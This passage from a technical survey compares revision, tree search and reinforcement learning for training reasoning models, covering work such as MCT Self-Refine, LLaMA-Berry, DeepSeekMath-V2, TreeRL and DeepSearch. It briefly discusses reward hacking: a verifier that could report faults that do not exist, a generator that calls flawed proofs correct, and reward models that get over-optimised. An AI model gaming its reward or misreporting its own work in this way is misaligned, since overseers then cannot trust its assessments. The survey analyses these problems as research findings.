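| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 (0.2) | 8.4 (0.5) | 7.8 (0.5) | 12.5 (0.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 (0.5) | 40.7 (0.9) | 42.2 (0.4) | 46.6 (0.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 (0.7) | 51.1 (0.4) | 52.8 (1.0) | 53.6 (0.5) |

Revision produced slightly better pairs than search for the two larger models, and for the 12-billion-parameter model its pairs were nearly as good as the answer-checked ones. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved equally with revision and search pairs, from 17.3% to 19.4%, but reached 30.6% with answer-checked pairs.

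The two methods differ by only 1.5 and 1.7 points for the larger Gemma models. The seeds varied how the models answered the test puzzles, and repeating the training could add more variation. The self-verification scores are also the best of four thresholds, which favours that method. For the smallest model, the other thresholds gave 5.6% to 6.5%, below its accuracy before training. But Qi and colleagues also tried several ways of forming revision pairs and kept the best.

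Revision's advantage over search did not vary consistently with difficulty. For the 4-billion-parameter model, revision was 4.9 points ahead on puzzles with two or three people, the sizes used in training, but 0.4 points behind on those with six to eight. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored the same on the smallest puzzles, and revision was ahead on the larger ones.

Judging solutions was a serious weakness of both methods. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of 50 right solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, so its acceptance raised the odds that a solution was right by a factor of only 1.2. The smallest model accepted 16 right solutions and 15 wrong ones, close to guessing. One round of training on self-verified pairs made the 4-billion-parameter model a much better judge. It then accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones.

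Revision could partly make up for poor judging by producing more correct solutions. In a sample of 100 solutions, one revision by the 4-billion-parameter model fixed 27 of the 41 wrong ones and made 12 of the 59 correct ones wrong, raising the number correct from 59 to 74. When the smallest model revised, it made nearly as many correct solutions wrong as it fixed, especially on harder puzzles.

Revision also used more computation. Qi and colleagues describe the amount as high but do not measure it, and they did not give the two methods equal amounts of computation. They report that successful corrections usually took three to five steps. SimpleSE needs 8 solutions and 128 verdicts per puzzle. If RevisionSE revised every solution four times and judged each version 16 times, as SimpleSE does, it would need up to 40 solutions and 640 verdicts.

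Extra computation could have improved SimpleSE as well. A second round of self-verification and training raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 40.7% to 43.3%, slightly more than one round with revision pairs, and a third raised it to 44.1%. The model's pass@32 stayed between 77% and 79% throughout, so these rounds mostly made it more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes. Qi and colleagues did not report pass@32 for revision, so it is unclear whether revision helped the model solve new puzzles.

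The experiments did not test revision pairs on mathematics, where SimpleSE gave only small gains, raising the 4-billion-parameter model from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500. They also left out two comparisons that would be especially useful for data collection, one with pairs chosen by a trained reward model and one with revised solutions that had passed an answer check.

### The comparisons side by side

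In the last two rows of this table, the models answered alone after fine-tuning. The other rows report results from search, sampling or revision at test time.

| Study | Methods compared | Controls | Access to right answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snell and colleagues | Successive revisions and independent solutions | Same revision model, number of solutions and type of selection | None | Revision narrowly ahead; a mix best on hard problems |
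| Chen and colleagues | Best-of-5, revision and tree search | Same policy model and judge; unequal computation | Only for the simulated judges | No significant gain over best-of-5 with language-model judges |
| Mirzaei | Self-Refine and self-judged best-of-8, each against voting | Same model and number of generated tokens | None | Neither better than voting |
| Gu and colleagues | Successive and independent solutions from reasoning models | Same model and number of solutions | None in the main tests, apart from public program tests | Independent solutions ahead |
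| *The Sequential Edge* | Successive refinement and voting | Same model and token budget | None | Refinement ahead by 6.6 to 8.9 points |
| *How Many Tries Does It Take?* | Program repair and new samples | Same model; different feedback and randomness | Error messages for repair | Repair equal or better for three of four models, with fewer tokens |
| *ReAPO* | Retries after failure and independent attempts | Same model and number of solutions | Answer check after each attempt | Retries more efficient at large budgets |
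| Dou and colleagues | Self-training with and without revised solutions | Same base model; number of solutions matched on HotpotQA | During training only | Revision ahead by 0.7 to 14.1 points |
| Qi and colleagues | DPO on pairs from self-verification and from revision | Same base model, puzzles and training method; unequal computation | None | Revision ahead for Gemma 3 4B and 12B, behind for 1B, tied for Qwen2.5-7B |

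## Combined methods and reinforcement learning on checked answers

Some methods combine search and revision, either by searching over rewritten solutions or by turning a whole search into one long solution that contains its own corrections. Reinforcement learning on checked answers can produce similar self-correction without any stored solutions, although published training recipes still use some.

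### Trees of complete solutions

In the tree searches described so far, each node is a partial solution and each move adds a step. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine*, made each node a complete solution and each move a rewrite. Their method, MCT Self-Refine, repeats four steps:

1. Select a solution from the tree, balancing its estimated quality against how often the search has visited it.
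2. Have the model critique the solution and rewrite it. The rewrite becomes a child of the original.
3. Have the model score the rewrite several times, from −100 to 100.
4. Update the values of the solutions it came from.

The ordinary Self-Refine loop continues from its latest draft, so one bad rewrite can spoil all the later ones. A tree search keeps the earlier drafts, so it can go back to one and rewrite it differently.

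The model tends to give its own solutions similar scores, which makes them hard to rank. The prompt therefore demands strict marking, and the method lowers any score above 95. If R is the set of scores for solution a, its value is the average of the lowest score and the mean score:

$$Q(a)=\tfrac12\big(\min R+\operatorname{mean} R\big)$$

The value then moves halfway towards the best rewrite's value. For example, scores of 40, 60 and 80 give a value of 50, and a rewrite worth 70 raises it to 60. The search stops rewriting a solution once it has enough rewrites and at least one has a higher value than the solution.

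The table shows the share of problems that Llama-3-8B solved, in per cent. Each rollout adds one rewrite.

| Test | One answer | One revision | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 96.7 |
| MATH | 24.4 | 35.7 | 47.1 | 58.2 |
| MATH, Level 5 only | 7.1 | 13.4 | 21.9 | 34.1 |
| AIME, 933 problems | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

The search stops early if it reaches the known right answer, according to the notes to the project's code by trotsky1997 (2024), in *MCTSr*, so these figures are probably not ordinary test accuracies. They resemble those from Huang and colleagues' loop that stopped at the right answer. They are weak evidence of accuracy on new questions, but they are relevant to data collection, where the right answer is available. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not report how many problems the same number of independent attempts would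 have solved.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-Berry*, used a similar tree but replaced the model's scores with a trained reward model that compares two solutions at a time. They trained it, starting from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, on 7.8 million pairs. Some pairs came from the human step labels in PRM800K and others from solutions with right and wrong answers. The reward model compares every pair of solutions in the tree. The method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, and it ranks the solutions by how many others they beat. With n solutions, the one in place k scores

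$$1-\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

so four solutions score 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This avoids the need for a consistent absolute scale, but the best of four wrong solutions also scores 1.

The next table separates the parts of the method, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 16 rollouts.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 76.6 | 6.7 |
| Self-Refine loop | 78.2 | 6.7 |
| Tree of rewrites, scored by the model itself | 81.4 | 6.7 |
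| Tree of rewrites, with the trained reward model | 96.1 | 26.7 |

The tree alone added about three points on GSM8K and nothing on AIME, so most of the gain came with the reward model. The scores in the last row may be too high, however. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the full method scored 92.4% with 16 rollouts, while the model scored 30.4% with one answer and 39.4% with a majority vote over eight rollouts. Such a small reward model is unlikely to pick the right answers that reliably. One of the paper's definitions of its measure could mean that any right solution in the tree counts, and 16 random guesses among four options would include the right one 99% of the time.

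The majority-vote results don't have this problem. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH500, a vote over 16 rollouts scored 39.6%, compared with 33.8% for a vote over 128 independent solutions. The tree search thus scored higher with fewer generations, even if each rollout counts as two, one for the critique and one for the rewrite. But in this comparison the model scored 5.8% with a single answer, far below the 24.4% that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured on the full MATH test. Differences in prompts or answer formats may explain part of the gain.

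Neither paper fine-tuned the policy model on these trees, although the drafts and rewrites could supply preference pairs and correction sequences.

### Flattening a search tree

A search tree can also be written out as a single trajectory that includes its failed branches. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this in *O1 Replication Journey* after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They studied eight examples of its reasoning, including one in mathematics that was 18,751 tokens long. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" often marked places where o1 reconsidered a step or tried another approach. The researchers thought this reasoning resembled a tree search with backtracking, written as continuous text.

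They built real trees with a fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B. A full tree with three continuations per step would have 59,049 steps at its tenth level, so they used a judge to limit which branches grew. The Math-Shepherd reward model struggled on hard problems, and they replaced it with OpenAI's o1-mini, which could mark each step as right or wrong. They then turned each tree into text:

1. Follow a path from the problem to the right answer.
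2. At a step on this path, try one wrong branch before taking the right one.
3. Inside the wrong branch, choose continuations at random until it ends.
4. Add the judge's explanation of the error and return to the right path.
5. Have GPT-4o rewrite the result so that it reads smoothly, while keeping the errors and corrections.

Training on the text without the last step worked poorly.

The kennel problem, with three Shepherds and two bulldogs to feed for a week, shows what these rules produce. This invented example takes two wrong branches:

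| Part of the tree | Text in the trajectory |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong branch from the problem | One dog of each breed eats 5 + 3 = 8 kg a day, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 kg a week. |
| Explanation | Wait, there are three Shepherds and two bulldogs, so this leaves out most of the dogs. |
| Right path | The Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day. |
| Wrong branch from that step | Adding 3 kg for the bulldogs gives 18 kg a day, or 126 kg a week. |
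| Explanation | But that feeds only one bulldog. |
| Right path | The bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kg a day. The total is 21 kg a day, or 21 × 7 = 147 kg a week. |

Joined together, the right-hand column is one training example. The clean solution from the same tree would contain only the two right-path rows.

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of DeepSeekMath-7B on 327 flattened trajectories, and separately on the 327 clean solutions from the same trees. The versions differed in their earlier fine-tuning data. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems was:

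| Earlier training data | Before (%) | Clean solutions (%) | Flattened trajectories (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abel | 37.2 | 38.6 | 47.0 |
| PRM800K | 29.0 | 34.8 | 42.8 |

Gains of 8.4 and 8.0 points are large for so few examples. But the flattened trajectories are longer than the clean solutions, and they contain explanations from a stronger judge and wording from GPT-4o. The model may have learned from that text as well as from the failed branches. One control would be to train on clean solutions that GPT-4o has expanded to the same length.

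One of the trained model's solutions shows that this training taught it to check its work, but not reliably. The problem asks for a + b, where a and b are unknown coefficients in a product of two polynomials. The model made an arithmetic error and got a = −3.5, then identified a contradiction with the constant term. After a line beginning "Wait a second", it corrected a to −3 and reached the right answer, −1. Just before that, it had treated −16 = −10 − 7 as correct.

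Flattened trajectories also contain the mistakes of the model that built the tree, and the fine-tuned model may make different ones. Kumar and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch limits what a model learns from stored corrections.

Copying a stronger model's solutions avoids building search trees. Part 2 of *o1 Replication Journey* reports that a model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of o1's long solutions did better on AIME than o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1.

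### A generator that judges its own proofs

Many proofs have no final answer to check, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier, a generative reward model that writes an analysis of a proof and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw scores 0. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for scores close to the mathematicians'.

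This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. When they included its rating in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so some of the rise may come from analyses that it rates highly but that are no better.

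The proof generator had a similar weakness to the models in the Self-Refine experiments. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for the proof and for the accuracy of its self-assessment. If s is the verifier's score, s′ the generator's own score and m the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

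$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

When m is 1, this gives:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model receives a higher reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for falsely claiming success, but a correct proof receives a far higher reward than either. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix errors before giving the final response.

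As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. For each new proof, the verifier writes many analyses, and the meta-verifier checks those that report faults. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets a 1. Unclear cases go to human experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

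Shao and colleagues tested the generator on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), running 32 independent threads per problem. In each thread, the generator wrote a proof with a self-assessment, then revised it until it gave itself full marks or reached the limit of eight attempts. This setup combines revision with best-of-N sampling. Raising the limit from one attempt to eight substantially increased the average score of the final proofs. Choosing the thread with the highest self-assigned score gave significantly better proofs than the average thread.

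The verifier that judged these proofs had also rewarded the generator in training, so over-optimisation could have inflated the scores somewhat. The experiment also lacks a comparison with 256 independent proofs, to match the maximum number of attempts, so extra computation may explain part of the gain from revision.

For the hardest problems, the researchers used a larger search, similar to beam search, that rewrites proofs at each step. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round it takes the 64 highest-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and writes one new proof per pair. It stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks. The maximum is 8,192 rewrites per problem, not counting the analyses.

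Mathematicians graded the results, which removes the concern about the verifier. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

### Reinforcement learning with an answer check

When a problem has a known final answer, reinforcement learning can use an answer check instead of a trained verifier. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

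1. The policy model writes a group of solutions to a problem.
2. The answer check gives each solution a reward, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The method compares each reward with the group's average.
4. Training makes the tokens of above-average solutions more likely and those of below-average solutions less likely.
5. The updated model writes the next group.

The comparison in the third step is the advantage:

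$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a group contains the four kennel solutions from the first section. One ends in 56, one in 49, and two in the correct answer, 147, though one of those two uses faulty reasoning. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the solutions with wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and those with the correct answer get +1. The false positive is therefore reinforced as strongly as the sound solution, as it would be in rejection sampling.

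With this method, unlike with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model also learns from wrong solutions. The solutions come from a nearly current version of the model, so they contain the mistakes the model makes now. But a group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no signal, because all its advantages are zero. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 solutions in a group will be wrong 85% of the time.

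This kind of training can also encourage revision within a single solution. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that contains a mistake and then corrects it gets the same reward as one that was right from the start. If such corrections lead to right answers more often, training makes them more common without a separate critic or stored corrections. But it also reinforces the tokens of the initial mistake, because every token in a successful solution gets the same advantage.

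### Search and process rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, relied on reinforcement learning without explicit search. Interconnects' commentary on its training, *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, describes attempts to reproduce o1 as moving strongly away from explicit search.

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DeepSeek team saw almost no improvement in reinforcement learning from a process reward model (PRM) derived from an earlier tree search. It also reports that the team found offline tree search, which collects its data before training, more prone to distribution shift and reward hacking than reinforcement learning on fresh solutions.

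Reward hacking can do more harm in reinforcement learning than in a search. A search that selects an overrated step may get that one problem wrong, but rewarding the step in reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar steps on every problem, and the next update can reinforce them again. The reward model therefore has to stay accurate under far more optimisation, or researchers have to keep retraining it.

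Process rewards can still help. Wang and colleagues improved Mistral-7B through reinforcement learning with their Math-Shepherd PRM. But the PRM was then poor at judging the improved model's solutions, which fits the DeepSeek team's concerns.

### Tree search inside reinforcement learning

TreeRL avoids a trained reward model by calculating process rewards from a new tree of solutions for each problem. The current policy first writes six full solutions. TreeRL then picks the two tokens in each solution where the policy was least certain, and samples two new endings from each of those points. This gives 30 solutions for about the same number of generated tokens as 16 independent ones, because many share a beginning. Hou and colleagues chose this design partly because ordinary Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) solved fewer problems than independent sampling with the same amount of computation.

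The value V of a step is the share of solutions passing through it that end in the right answer. Its reward compares that value with the average over all solutions and with the value of the step before it:

$$R=\frac{\big(V-V_{\text{all}}\big)+\big(V-V_{\text{previous}}\big)}{\sqrt{L}}$$

L is the number of solutions that contain the step. Dividing by its square root keeps shared beginnings from dominating the training.

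Suppose half of all solutions to the kennel problem are right, but three of the four that begin with 3 × 5 = 15 are right. The reward for that first step is (0.25 + 0.25)/2, or 0.25. If the fourth solution then counts only one bulldog, the reward for that wrong step is (0 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.75), or −1.25. Ordinary GRPO would penalise the correct first step in that solution along with the mistake.

Hou and colleagues compared TreeRL with reinforcement learning on independent solutions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics tests and one programming test.

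| Model | Before | Independent solutions | TreeRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM4-9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

TreeRL scored higher with all three models, by 1.3 to 2.9 points. For Qwen-2.5-14B, accuracy was almost the same on MATH500 (81.7% against 81.6%) but rose from 22.2% to 28.0% on AIME 2024. The comparison matched the number of generated tokens, but each update used 480 solutions with TreeRL and 256 without it, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

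*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used MCTS only on problems that the model solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, where independent samples most often give no training signal. If the search finds no correct solution, the method trains against the wrong solution that the model was most confident in. It stores correct solutions and reuses them later to avoid repeating long searches. Building one search tree for a very hard problem took about 18 minutes.

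The DeepSearch experiments started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and compared DeepSearch with continuing that training. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Further training | Steps | GPU-hours | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 61.70 |
| Ordinary | 325 | 326 | 61.78 |
| Ordinary | 785 | 789 | 62.08 |
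| Ordinary | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95 |

DeepSearch was 1.17 points ahead at almost equal computation. Additional ordinary training did not close the gap, so the search probably found something that independent sampling missed. The paper also claims a 72-fold gain in efficiency over the training of the starting model, but this is misleading because DeepSearch depends on that earlier training.

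The details of the search mattered as much as the decision to use one. Wu and colleagues' first version lowered average accuracy to 60.27% and MATH accuracy from 92.2% to 87.0%. A new rule for updating step values raised the average to 61.38%, and giving each step its own value instead of the final outcome raised it to 61.85%. The rest of the gain came from changing how training normalises rewards and from comparing all open branches when choosing where to search next. Training against a random wrong solution gave 62.09%, compared with 62.95% for the most confident wrong solution.

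### Revision inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also directly train a model to revise its solutions, as SCoRe does with two successive attempts. *iGRPO* (2026) adds best-of-N selection. The model first writes several drafts of a solution, and iGRPO keeps the one with the highest reward. The model then writes a group of new solutions with that draft as context, and GRPO trains it on those.

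The drafts improve along with the model, so the model does not keep training on outdated attempts. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, the best of eight drafts is right 83% of the time. When the draft is right, the model can get the reward by repeating it, which resembles the collapse that Kumar and colleagues observed. But if every new solution is right, the advantages are zero and the group of solutions has no effect on training. Most of the learning should therefore come from problems where the draft helps only some of the time.

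With the same number of sampled solutions, *iGRPO* outperformed ordinary GRPO on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also outperformed methods that train the model to critique or verify its work. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B scored 85.6% on AIME 2024 and 79.6% on AIME 2025 after iGRPO training, but it was already a strong model, so these scores don't measure the gain from revision.

### Where training still uses stored trajectories

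Reinforcement learning has not made collected trajectories unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1's training, as Interconnects describes it, had four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on reasoning data written by an earlier model, R1-Zero.
2. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. Rejection sampling, with about three-quarters reasoning problems and one-quarter general requests.
4. Further reinforcement learning, using checked answers for reasoning and reward models for general preferences.

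The first and third stages use stored solutions. The first prepares the model for reinforcement learning, and the third begins adapting it for general use. Neither stage needs a tree search or a separate critic.

Other projects use stored trajectories at similar points. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B on a public dataset before starting TreeRL. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues used rejection-sampling fine-tuning to combine proof writing and verification in one model. That model became the starting point for the next verifier. DeepSearch uses stored solutions during reinforcement learning. When the model still fails on a problem that an earlier search solved, training combines the stored solution with new attempts, so the model can keep learning from a success it rarely reproduces.
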